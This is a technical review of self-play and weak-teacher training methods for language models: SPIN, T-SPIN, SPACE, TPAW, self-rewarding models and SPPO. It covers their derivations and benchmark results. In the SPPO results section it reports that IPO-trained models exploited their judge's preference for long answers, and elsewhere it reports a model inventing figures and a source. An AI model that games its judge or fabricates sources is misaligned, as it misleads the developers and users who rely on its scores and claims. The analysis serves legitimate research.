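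This doesn't include training the weak teachers, which went through reinforcement learning on the same data. A developer who trains a teacher for only one student could therefore lose much of the saving. The method makes more sense when a trained small model already exists or when several students will learn from it.

The teacher doesn't have to be good at the task. On Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying, a teacher that solved only 29% of problems helped its student reach about 88%. Later in training, little of the student's update lay along the weak model's direction, so the weak model seems to matter mostly at the start.

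#### Two ways it can fail

Since OPRD only changes the size of existing updates, it can't help when there are none. On Knights and Knaves, a 1.7B student gave mostly invalid answers, so most groups of answers received identical rewards and provided no signal. OPRD stayed below 20%, while plain on-policy distillation from a larger teacher reached 40.5%. Park and colleagues suggest a short round of distillation or SFT first, so that the student produces some valid answers.

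The weak model's shift can also include an unhelpful change. On the Color Cube puzzle, the weak model wrote much longer answers before reinforcement learning than after it, so its shift strongly favoured short answers. The student's answers quickly became shorter, and its score stalled at 52.5%, below the score from reinforcement learning alone. Using step 30 of the weak model's training as the "before" checkpoint, after most of the shortening had happened, raised the student's score to 89.5%. Developers can easily check for this problem before starting by comparing the average length of the two checkpoints' answers.

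### What limits each method

| Method | What it needs while training the student | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-OPD | A weak model from before and after reinforcement learning | The reward the weak model learned, and whether it makes sense on the student's answers |
| Waypoint-OPD | The same, plus a checkpoint from the middle | The same, though it filters out some unreliable changes |
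| W2S-OPD | Any two weak models, or one with two prompts | What the difference between them represents |
| OPRD | Two weak checkpoints and a checker | What the checker can test, and whether the student ever succeeds |

Park and colleagues tested three of the methods on AIME 2024 and two puzzle tasks. OPRD averaged 60.8, W2S-OPD 49.2 and Direct-OPD 37.8, compared with 45.4 for reinforcement learning alone. OPRD had an important advantage over the other two methods because it used a checker that showed whether the student's answers were right. Reinforcement learning alone also used the checker, so OPRD's 15-point lead over it is better evidence of the weak model's contribution.

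Direct-OPD's low score is harder to interpret. It was 8 points below plain on-policy distillation, whereas Hou and colleagues found Direct-OPD better in all six of their comparisons. Park and colleagues used settings from the original papers, but Direct-OPD needs a different penalty for each pair of models, so poor tuning may account for much of the difference. A developer without labelled problems for tuning could easily get a similarly bad result.

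Without a checker, the student depends on what the weak model learned. A 1.5B model gets no useful reward on problems it never solves, so its shift can't contain much specific knowledge about them, but it may contain general habits that also help a stronger model. Yu and colleagues looked at the tokens that the reinforcement-learning pair strengthened most in 200 solutions. Planning accounted for 15.7% of these tokens, compared with 8.6% of all tokens, while carrying out calculations accounted for 24.0%, compared with 40.7% of all tokens. If planning habits account for most of the benefit, a student that already plans well should gain less.

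It's less clear what the student learns from W2S-OPD's size pair. A 4B model differs from a 0.6B one in knowledge, style, answer length and much else, and the method adds all of these differences at once. Its 6-point gain on mathematics shows that this can help, but it may not help with another pair or subject.

All of the reinforcement-learning pairs still need a checker, but it is applied to a smaller model, where each attempt takes less compute, and what that model learned is then reused. This saves compute on tasks such as mathematics and code. For tasks that no program can check, the weak model would have to learn from a judge, and its policy shift could pass the judge's errors on to the student. Of the pairs tested, only the two ordinary models of different sizes needed neither a checker nor reference solutions, and they produced a much smaller improvement.

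## Running self-play fine-tuning (SPIN)

A developer who has good example answers but no second model, judge or checker would normally use the examples for SFT and stop when scores level off. SPIN is a way to get more out of the same examples. It starts from a model that has already been through SFT, and each round has four steps:

1. The current model writes one answer to each prompt in the SFT dataset.
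2. The developer pairs each of these answers with the example answer to the same prompt.
3. A copy of the model trains to favour the example over the model's own answer, with the current model frozen as a reference.
4. The trained copy becomes the current model for the next round.

The model needs to generate new answers for each round. When Chen and colleagues kept training on the first round's answers, most of the improvement came in the first two passes through the data, and more passes never matched the score from a second round with new answers.

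### The loss as a two-player game

Chen and colleagues derive the training loss from a game. One player is a scoring function $f(x,y)$, which should give example answers high scores and the old model's answers low ones. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big)\big],\qquad \ell(s)=\log(1+e^{-s})$$

where $y$ is the example answer and $y'$ is the old model's. Simply maximising the difference between the scores would also separate the two kinds of answer, but the scores could then grow without limit. The logistic loss $\ell$ flattens out once the difference is large.

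The opponent is a language model that tries to write high-scoring answers without moving far from the old model $p_t$. It looks for the distribution $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[f(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_t)$$

This has the same form as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so the solution is again $p\propto p_t\,e^{f/\lambda}$. The derivation then restricts $f$ to functions for which this solution is itself a language model $p_\theta$. Solving for $f$ gives

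$$f(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}$$

apart from a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels in the loss. One network can now play both parts, because training the scoring function also produces the next opponent. Substituting $f$ into the scoring function's loss gives the SPIN loss:

$$L_{\text{SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

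This is the DPO loss with the example as the preferred answer, the model's own answer as the rejected one, and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. The important difference is that SPIN assumes the example is better, whereas DPO relies on a person or a judge to compare the two answers. SPIN therefore trains the model away from its own answer even when that answer is better than the example.

DPO also usually makes one run over a fixed set of comparisons, while SPIN replaces the rejected answers and the reference model every round. DPO assumes a particular formula for how preferences arise from rewards, but SPIN's stopping result only requires the loss to be convex and decreasing, so other losses would also work.

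### Where training stops

Chen and colleagues prove two theorems, which assume unlimited samples and a model that can represent the distribution of example answers, $p_{\text{data}}$. One concerns when training stops. If the model's answers already follow $p_{\text{data}}$, leaving the model unchanged gives the lowest possible loss. If they don't, there is some value of $\lambda$ for which changing the model lowers the loss.

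When the generated answers have the same distribution as the examples, swapping an example with a generated answer doesn't change the distribution of the pair, so a score difference of $s$ is as likely as one of $-s$. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average of $\ell(s)$ and $\ell(-s)$ is at least $\ell(0)$, which is the loss if the model doesn't change, so no update can lower the expected loss.

The other theorem gives the exact result of a fully optimised round with the logistic loss:

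$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Training raises the probability of answers that the model gives less often than they appear in the examples, and lowers the probability of those it gives more often. A smaller $\lambda$ makes these changes larger.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B. Let $g=\log\big(p(A)/p(B)\big)$ be the log-odds of A. Taking logarithms in the formula gives

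$$g_{\text{data}}-g_{\text{new}}=\left(1-\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)\big(g_{\text{data}}-g_{\text{old}}\big)$$

Each exact round therefore multiplies the remaining gap in log-odds by $1-1/\lambda$. The table shows A's probability when the examples give A 80% of the time and the model starts at 50%.

| λ | Gap multiplied by | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.569 | 0.622 | 0.663 |
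| 2 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.771 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.864 | 0.774 | 0.808 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.941 | 0.500 | 0.941 |
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.999999 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

When $\lambda$ is above 1, the model approaches the examples without overshooting. When $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 1, it overshoots by less each iteration. At 0.5 it keeps overshooting by the same amount, and below 0.5 it overshoots by more each iteration.

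The published run used $\lambda=0.1$ in every round but the last. At that value, if training reached the exact minimum in each round, the odds would be about a million to one in favour of A after the first round and about $10^{48}$ to one against A after the second. These odds follow from the theorem, and the paper does not report them. The trained model plainly did not swing like this, so each round must have stopped far short of the minimum.

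Chen and colleagues trained for two passes at a very low learning rate. In a real dataset, each prompt comes with one example and one generated answer, both long texts that appear only once. The model can keep lowering the loss by making the example more probable relative to the generated answer, so there may be no minimum to reach. The run's stability therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a run with different settings will be stable. However, Chen and colleagues report that extra passes in the first round left the scores roughly level.

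The SPIN paper raised $\lambda$ to 5.0 in the last round because the model was close to convergence. That fits the formula, since an exact step at $\lambda = 5.0$ closes only a fifth of the gap.

### The published run

The starting model was zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on about 200,000 conversations from the UltraChat dataset. Chen and colleagues sampled 50,000 prompts from the same conversations, using only the first exchange of each. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's answers as rejected answers, which doubled the number of pairs to 100,000. The peak learning rate was $5\times10^{-7}$ in the first two rounds and $10^{-7}$ in the last two.

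On eight A100 GPUs, generating the answers took 1.45 hours per round. Training took 4.32 hours in the first round and 8.64 hours in each later round, so the whole run took about 36 hours.

The tests cover science questions (ARC), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), common sense (Winogrande and HellaSwag), school mathematics (GSM8K) and knowledge of many subjects (MMLU).

| Model | ARC | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average |
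|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.41 | 43.73 | 74.19 | 26.76 | 82.85 | 60.92 | 58.14 |
| Round 1 | 63.40 | 49.18 | 72.69 | 35.10 | 84.38 | 60.03 | 60.80 |
| Round 2 | 65.19 | 55.17 | 72.30 | 35.78 | 84.96 | 59.34 | 62.12 |
| Round 3 | 65.96 | 54.91 | 73.56 | 38.06 | 85.41 | 59.93 | 62.97 |
| Round 4 | 65.87 | 54.90 | 73.72 | 38.97 | 85.54 | 59.99 | 63.16 |
| One more epoch of SFT instead | 57.76 | 44.39 | 75.77 | 25.85 | 81.69 | 57.89 | 57.23 |

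GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three quarters of the gain in the average. MMLU fell by 0.9 points, which isn't surprising for a method that adds no new facts. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades open-ended answers out of 10, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 by the third round.

The last row tests whether the model simply needed more SFT. Another pass through the full dataset lowered the average by 0.9 points, and in a separate run from Mistral-7B, second and third passes added no more than 1%. This is good evidence that repeating the examples doesn't explain the gain, but SPIN also got more training. It processed about 700,000 pairs over four rounds, counting repeats, while the extra SFT pass covered about 200,000 conversations.

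Chen and colleagues also compare SPIN with the same starting model trained by DPO on 62,000 comparisons ranked by GPT-4. The DPO model averaged 61.31, which SPIN passed in its second round. Running DPO on those comparisons after SPIN raised the average further, from 63.16 to 64.05.

SFT and SPIN have the same target distribution, so any advantage must come from how they approach it with limited data. SFT raises the probability of the example answers, and lowers that of other answers only as a side effect. SPIN directly lowers the probability of answers the model gives. One prompt in the paper asks how commuters in Southampton travel. In the example answer, the respondent admits to having no current data, but the model gave exact percentages, which it had probably made up. SPIN then used that answer as a rejected one, and the next version of the model gave no percentages.

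Part of what the model learned may have been style. Given a similar prompt about economic growth in the town of Horsham, the third-round model also began with a disclaimer that it lacked recent data. It then forecast growth of 2.3% a year and attributed the forecast to a 2019 report, whereas the example answer contains no figures.

### Who was the teacher?

Chen and colleagues describe the example answers as human-annotated, but OpenAI's Turbo models wrote UltraChat's conversations, including the answers this run treated as preferred. The self-play itself needed no teacher, since no outside model ranked the answers or commented on them. But because the preferred answers came from a teacher, the run is best seen as a more thorough way of distilling that teacher.

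The paper gives no scores for the Turbo models on these tests, so it can't show that the student surpassed its teacher. In a new run, a developer can check this by testing the teacher and the student on the same tests with the same prompts.

There is little reason to expect SPIN to produce a model better than its examples, because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, a fixed target limits performance. A model that matched the distribution of its examples exactly might still beat their source on a test by always giving its most probable answer, as the chess models did, but a model that reached the same distribution through SFT would have the same advantage.

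The formula also predicts that SPIN will make a model worse if it is already better than the examples. Suppose the examples are right 80% of the time and the model 95% of the time, again with only two possible answers. An exact round with $\lambda=2$ lowers the model to about 90%, and further rounds bring it closer to 80%. Before starting, a developer should compare a sample of the model's answers with the examples. If readers often prefer the model's answers, the developer should not use those examples as the target.

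### Attempts to repeat the result

Three later papers reran SPIN as a baseline for their own methods, T-SPIN, SPACE and TPAW, which are described below. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used the same starting model as the original SPIN experiments and the same number of prompts from the same dataset. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same group, also used that starting model, but its main results are for Mistral-7B without SFT. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) first fine-tuned two newer models on UltraChat, then ran SPIN on 50,000 of its conversations.

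| SPIN run | Starting model | Tests | Start | After each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Zephyr-7B after SFT | 6 | 58.14 | 60.80, 62.12, 62.97, 63.16 |
| T-SPIN paper | Zephyr-7B after SFT | 10 | 38.56 | 40.07, 39.84, 41.14, 40.92, 40.62 |
| SPACE paper | Mistral-7B | 10 | 48.42 | 48.51, 47.82, 49.33, 48.61, 48.57 |
| TPAW paper | Qwen2.5-1.5B after SFT | 6 | 56.28 | 57.13, 57.26, 57.47, 57.61 |
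| TPAW paper | Llama-3.1-8B after SFT | 6 | 63.93 | 64.82, 64.73, 64.80, 64.88 |

SPIN finished above its starting point in every run in the table, though by only 0.15 points on Mistral-7B. The gains are much smaller than those Chen and colleagues reported. On the same six tests, the TPAW paper found gains of 1.3 and 0.9 points instead of 5.0. Its models were newer and started with higher GSM8K scores, so they may have had less to learn from the same conversations.

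The T-SPIN paper comes closest to a replication. On GSM8K, its SPIN model rose from 25.85 to 33.32 after four rounds, compared with 38.97 in the original SPIN paper. A fifth round raised it to 35.54, but by then MMLU had fallen from 56.90 to 53.59. The average benchmark score peaked in the third round.

Researchers with a rival method ran all of these comparisons, and they had less reason to tune SPIN than their own method. Some details also differed. For instance, the T-SPIN paper used 50,000 generated answers in every round, while Chen and colleagues also kept those from the round before. The Mistral-7B run is the least informative about SPIN as its developers intended it, because it skipped the initial SFT. I still expect a new run to gain a point or two, not five.

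The extra-SFT control also gave inconsistent results across papers. In the T-SPIN paper, SFT on the full 200,000 conversations raised Zephyr-7B's average from 38.56 to 42.01, higher than any round of SPIN. Its GSM8K score rose from 25.85 to 42.25. But Li and colleagues found that more epochs of SFT didn't improve their models further. The benefit of more SFT seems to depend on the details of the run, so anyone claiming a gain from SPIN has to tune the SFT baseline too.

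### Why later rounds can make the model worse

As the model improves, its answers become harder to tell from the examples. If a generated answer is identical to its example, the two terms in the SPIN loss cancel, and the loss is $\log 2$ for every model. In the T-SPIN paper, Wang and colleagues attribute SPIN's instability to this shrinking difference between answers and examples, because any model would minimise the loss once the difference disappeared.

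Identical pairs seem to be only part of the explanation, because they provide no training signal and by themselves would leave the model unchanged. Long answers also rarely match word for word, even when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the examples. A more likely problem is that the consistent differences between examples and generated answers shrink, while chance differences between individual texts remain. The model can then still lower its training loss by memorising which text was the example, which may damage it.

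SPIN also penalizes good tokens in rejected answers. *Token-Level Self-Play with Importance-Aware Guidance for Large Language Models* points out that these tokens become more common as the model improves, yet SPIN treats every token alike. The paper proposes weighting tokens by importance, as estimated by a stronger teacher model. This isn't much help to a developer who chose SPIN because no stronger model was available.

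#### The examples can become less likely

The SPIN loss depends only on the change in the example answer's log-probability minus the change in that of the model's own answer. If training lowers the first log-probability by 2 and the second by 5, this difference grows from 0 to 3. With $\lambda=0.1$, the loss then falls from 0.693 to 0.554, even though the model is now less likely to write the example answer.

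In the first round of SPIN on Mistral-7B, Wang and colleagues found that the model's probability of giving the example answers fell while their margin over its own answers grew. Li and colleagues saw the same decline. If both kinds of answer become less likely, the probability must shift to other text that nobody has checked. Developers can easily watch for this by logging the log-probabilities of the two kinds of answer separately, preferably on held-out examples.

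#### Reward and generation can disagree

SPIN rewards an answer for becoming more likely than it was under the previous model, but generation depends only on the current probability. Suppose the previous model gave the dataset's answer a log-probability of −100 and its own answer −60, and training changes these to −95 and −65. The dataset's answer now has the higher reward, but the new model is still $e^{30}$ times more likely to generate the previous model's answer.

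Wang and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in nearly half of the pairs in the second round of SPIN on Zephyr-7B. A model tends to assign high probability to its own answers, and even a model that matched its examples perfectly would give the example the lower probability in about half of all pairs, by symmetry. The mismatch is a reason not to treat SPIN's training reward as a measure of progress, but it doesn't prove that the method has failed.

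### T-SPIN

T-SPIN changes the loss in two ways. It drops the reference model, and it adds a third answer $y_0$, which the initial model writes once before training begins:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\alpha\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\big)+\beta\,\ell\big(\alpha\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)-\alpha\log p_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The model should rank the example above its latest answer, and its latest answer above its original one. If the latest answer becomes identical to the example, the second term still provides a training signal. Without a reference model, the reward also depends only on the probabilities the model uses to write. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha=1$, with $\beta=0$ in the first round and 0.1 afterwards.

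T-SPIN raised Zephyr-7B's average score on ten tests from 38.56 to 39.75, 42.56, 42.79, 43.23 and 43.47 in successive rounds, without the dips seen in SPIN. It finished 2.9 points above SPIN and 1.5 above SFT, which used four times as many examples. Without the term containing the original answers, its final average was 41.79.

Most of T-SPIN's lead over SFT comes from IFEval, an instruction-following test, where T-SPIN scored 31.08 and SFT 19.31. That gap alone adds 1.2 points to the difference in averages. The starting model scored only 2.76 on IFEval, far below the 23.63 that the SPACE paper reports for plain Mistral-7B. A score that low may well reflect a problem with the prompt format, in which case some of the gain is recovery from that problem. On GSM8K, T-SPIN scored 40.67, slightly below SFT.

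The new loss also lacks SPIN's stopping point. In the two-answer example, exact T-SPIN training with these settings would raise A's probability from 50% to 80% in the first round, which matches the examples, then lower it to 54% in the second and raise it to 75% in the third. Once the model matches the examples, the first term in the loss favours giving both answers equal probability, and the second term is too weak to counter this. As with SPIN, these figures assume fully optimised rounds, and the steady scores suggest that the real rounds stopped much earlier. Experiments on some models support T-SPIN's stability, but the loss does not guarantee it.

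The extra term also relies on the latest answers being better than the original ones. If an early round goes wrong, T-SPIN will reinforce the mistake.

### SPACE

SPACE keeps the reference model but scores the two answers separately. With one generated answer per example, its loss is

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(y))+\log\sigma(-r(y'))\big],\qquad r(y)=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}$$

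The SPACE loss treats the task as classifying each answer as an example or a generated text. Its first term falls only when the example becomes more likely, regardless of the generated answer. If the example's log-probability drops by 2 and the generated answer's by 5, as before, the SPACE loss rises from 1.39 to 2.13, so training discourages a change that would lower the SPIN loss.

If a round of SPACE is solved exactly, the model matches the distribution of the examples, and later rounds leave it there. In the two-answer case, SPIN with $\lambda=1$ would do the same. On Mistral-7B, SPACE raised the average score from 48.42 to 52.43 over five rounds, improving every round, while SPIN peaked at 49.33. The examples also became more likely during SPACE training.

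Generating more answers per prompt had stopped helping by the third round. The average score after that round was 51.83 with either one or three answers per prompt, and 51.75 with seven. A round took about 4 hours on eight H100 GPUs with one answer per prompt and over 18 hours with seven.

### TPAW

TPAW uses older versions of the model to steady the training. Li and colleagues take rejected answers from the last three checkpoints instead of one, and use each of those checkpoints as a reference. For checkpoint $j$, the score of an answer is

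$$P_j(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_j(y\mid x)}$$

and the loss adds two kinds of weight:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \beta_j\,\ell\big(\alpha_j P_j(x,y)-P_j(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

The weight $\alpha_j$ is meant to stop the examples from becoming less likely. It is normally 1, but rises to 6 when the example's score is zero or negative. Suppose the example scores −0.2 and the generated answer −0.5. SPIN would compute a margin of 0.3, which favors the example. TPAW multiplies the example's score by 6, which turns the margin into −0.7, so training pushes harder to raise the example's score. The examples' scores rose during training and ended positive with this weighting, but kept falling without it.

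The weight $\beta_j$ is larger for references under which the model separates the two answers poorly. It is proportional to $e^{-\gamma m_j}$, where $m_j$ is the margin before reweighting and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Margins of 0.2, 1 and 2 would give weights of about 48%, 32% and 20%. The weighting is meant to keep training from concentrating on comparisons that earlier rounds already handled.

| Test and model | Start | SPIN, round 4 | TPAW, round 4 |
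|---|---|---|---|
| Original six tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.28 | 57.61 | 57.76 |
| Original six tests, Llama-3.1-8B | 63.93 | 64.88 | 65.77 |
| Six harder tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.40 | 14.14 | 14.64 |
| Six harder tests, Llama-3.1-8B | 17.69 | 19.60 | 20.84 |
| GSM8K after training on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.25 | 54.59 | 56.94 |

TPAW is slightly ahead in every row. Its 2.4-point lead on GSM8K is about 31 of the 1,319 test questions. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so this lead could be due to chance, though a question-by-question comparison might rule that out. In their case studies, Li and colleagues found that the GSM8K gains came mainly from more consistent reasoning steps, and that arithmetic errors could remain.

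In experiments that removed one component at a time, removing the team of checkpoints hurt performance most. But using more than three checkpoints slightly lowered performance, possibly because the early ones wrote worse answers. The paper also acknowledges that the quality of the SFT dataset still limits the result, as it does for T-SPIN and SPACE. All three methods are designed to make better use of the examples, but they add no information about which answers are right.

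Of these methods, SPACE has the best theoretical case, because its loss keeps the examples' probability from falling and preserves the right stopping point. No good evidence yet shows which method scores highest, because the SPACE and T-SPIN papers share their starting models but not all of their tests, and the TPAW paper used other models. A sensible first step is to run one round each of SPIN and SPACE on the same prompts, alongside well-tuned SFT, before running more rounds.

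Ready-made code is also worth checking, because it may not implement the same method. verl's *Recipe* (2025), from the documentation of an open-source reinforcement-learning library, uses the name SPIN for a rather different procedure. The model writes several answers to a school mathematics problem, a rule ranks them, and the model trains on the resulting pair with the DPO loss. Both answers in the pair come from the model, so the example answers no longer limit how good it can get. The limits are instead how well the rule can identify better answers and what the model can already produce.

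## Self-play scored by a judge or a checker

SPIN cannot further improve a model that already writes like the examples it trains on. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University, describes this limit and adds that SPIN needs an example answer to every prompt. Scoring the model's own answers removes both restrictions, because training no longer requires examples and can favor an answer better than any of them. The score comes from a judge, a program, the model's own majority vote or the rules of a game, and the model can improve only in ways that the score reflects.

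### A model that judges itself

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B and two small sets of examples. One held 3,200 human-written answers from the Open Assistant dataset. The other held 1,630 examples of grading, which a fine-tuned model had written and the researchers had kept only where its grades agreed with human rankings. SFT on both sets produced a first model, M1, which could answer prompts and grade answers. Each round then had five steps:

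1. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts.
2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model graded each answer out of 5, three times, and the average became the score. The rubric added a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair, unless their scores were equal.
5. DPO trained the model on the pairs.

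The first round used 3,964 pairs and produced M2, and the second used 6,942 and produced M3. The win rate in the table comes from AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 prompts against its own answers.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
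| GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| As a judge: pairs ranked as people ranked them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| As a judge: full marks given to people's first choice | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| As a judge: whole ranking the same as people's | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

The win rate doubled, but the answers also became 2.3 times as long. Model judges tend to favour long answers, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models, though people can favour long answers too. On tests with fixed answers, scores fell between M1 and M3 by 2.6 points on GSM8K, 4.4 on ARC and 3.6 on a test of factual questions, while MMLU stayed level. The researchers conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

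In self-rewarding, the judge is meant to improve along with the model, which would keep raising the limit on the model's performance. The evidence for this is modest. Pairwise accuracy rose by 1.7 points in the first round and 1.3 in the second, on a test of roughly 1,500 pairs with a standard error of about one point. Two measures of correlation between the model's scores and people's rankings also rose in both rounds, but the last two measures in the table were flat or fell slightly in the second. Accuracy rose far more, from 65.1% to 78.7%, before any self-play, when the model trained on grading examples filtered using people's rankings.

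The loop also used other models. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had tuned on a large set of human annotations, wrote the prompts. Claude 2 compared checkpoints on 253 validation prompts to determine when each DPO run should stop. A developer who copies the method without an outside judge to choose the stopping point may get a different result.

### A game against the current model

A judge's preferences can also go round in a circle. It may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no single score per answer can represent that. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, therefore treat training as a game. Two language models answer the same prompt, and each tries to write the answer that the judge prefers:

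$$\max_{p}\;\min_{p'}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p,\;y'\sim p'}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

Here $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$ is the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$. The solution is a model that no opponent can beat more than half the time. In the circular example, if the judge always follows its preferences, the solution gives each of the three answers a third of the time.

Their method, SPPO, approaches the solution by having the model play its current self. In each round, the ideal update is

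$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ p_t\mid x)}$$

where $P(y\succ p_t\mid x)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a random answer from the current model, and $\eta$ is the step size.

Suppose there are two possible answers, the judge prefers A to B 70% of the time, and the model gives each half the time. Half of A's matches are against another A and count as half a win each, so A's overall win rate is 60% and B's is 40%. With $\eta=5$, the probability of A rises to 73% after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three. If 70% of the examples were A, SPIN would instead move the probability of A toward 70% and keep it there.

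SPPO therefore exaggerates the judge's preferences. If the judge chose A only 51% of the time, the model would still end up always answering A, though it would take longer to get there. A slight but consistent preference for longer answers could grow in the same way when two answers are otherwise equal.

To train a network towards the update, Wu and colleagues use a squared loss:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\Big(P(y\succ p_t\mid x)-\tfrac12\Big)\right)^2\right]$$

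Training should raise the probability of an answer that wins more than half its matches and lower the probability of one that wins fewer. Each answer has its own target, whereas the DPO and SPIN losses depend only on the difference between two answers.

The average of the models from all rounds provably approaches the game's solution if every round reaches its exact optimum and $\eta$ shrinks as the planned number of rounds grows. The published run had three rounds, kept the last model instead of the average, and set $\eta$ to 1,000. An answer that wins 70% of its matches should then gain 200 in log-probability, but an answer that starts at −150 can gain at most 150 because log-probability cannot exceed 0. The proof supports the direction of the update but is little help in predicting where this run should have ended.

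#### Results by round

In each round, the student model wrote five answers to each of about 20,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The judge, a 0.4-billion-parameter model called PairRM that was trained on human preferences, compared the five answers with one another, and the student trained on the best and the worst. Since the judge was much smaller than the students, which had 7 and 8 billion parameters, this is also a form of weak-to-strong training.

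The table compares SPPO with IPO, a related loss that fits only the difference between two answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4 Turbo's tendency to favour long answers. The last column averages the six tests from the original SPIN experiments.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Answer length | Six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, start | 17.1 | 14.7 | 1,676 | 65.7 |
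| SPPO, round 1 | 24.8 | 23.5 | 1,855 | 66.7 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 26.9 | 27.6 | 2,019 | 66.8 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.5 | 31.0 | 2,163 | 66.4 |
| IPO, round 1 | 23.8 | 20.8 | 1,693 | 66.5 |
| IPO, round 2 | 21.1 | 23.4 | 2,660 | 64.7 |
| IPO, round 3 | 20.1 | 22.5 | 2,760 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, start | 22.9 | 22.6 | 1,899 | 68.4 |
| SPPO on Llama, round 3 | 38.8 | 39.9 | 2,066 | 70.3 |

The IPO rows are an example of a model exploiting its judge. According to PairRM, each IPO model beat the one before it, and the last one also beat the last SPPO model. But the length-controlled win rate fell in both later rounds, and the answers grew by over 1,000 characters. Wu and colleagues believe that IPO exploited PairRM's bias towards long answers. A developer who looked only at PairRM's comparisons would have picked the IPO model, which was 8.5 points worse by length-controlled win rate.

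Length also explains some of SPPO's success on plain win rate. In one variant, Wu and colleagues estimated each answer's win rate from two answers instead of five. The final model's answers were shorter, averaging 1,961 characters rather than 2,163. Its plain win rate was almost three points lower, at 28.2%, but its length-controlled win rate was about the same, at 28.3%.

After the third and final round of training, using PairRM to choose the best of 16 answers still raised the Mistral model's length-controlled win rate from 28.5% to 32.1%. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model hadn't over-optimised against its judge. But the six-test average slipped in that round, and they suggest that following the judge's preferences may sometimes harm general ability.

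#### What later versions change

Two successors to SPPO address the weaknesses shown by the two-answer example. *RSPO* (2025) warns that over several rounds a model can drift far from its starting point and produce text that a small judge such as PairRM scores unreliably. It adds a penalty for moving away from the original fine-tuned model. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that SPPO's preference margins are uncalibrated, and adjusts them according to how similar the two answers are in meaning. This could help when the judge strongly prefers one of two answers that say much the same thing.

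Work on self-rewarding has gone in a similar direction. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that the original approach does poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps instead of whole answers. It also describes an earlier variant in which the model grades its own judgments. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt that tells the judge not to let the length or order of the answers influence it. Such an instruction is easy to add, but a developer still has to check whether it works, for example by padding some answers with empty sentences and counting how often the verdict changes.

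*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyses several methods of this kind and shows that a DPO-style version of SPPO implicitly pulls the model towards an expert defined by the judge's preferences. While SPIN imitates the writers of its examples, preference self-play imitates an expert that may never have existed, so the new ceiling is set by the quality of the judge's preferences.

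Without an outside judge, self-play can only shift probability toward the answers the model already gives most often, which is called sharpening. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version in which the reward for an answer is the model's own log-probability. With a reward scale of 1, a round of training, carried out exactly, squares every probability and rescales them to sum to 1. A model that gives one answer 60% and another 40% moves to 69% and 31% after one round, then to 84% and 16% after two.

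### Python as the referee

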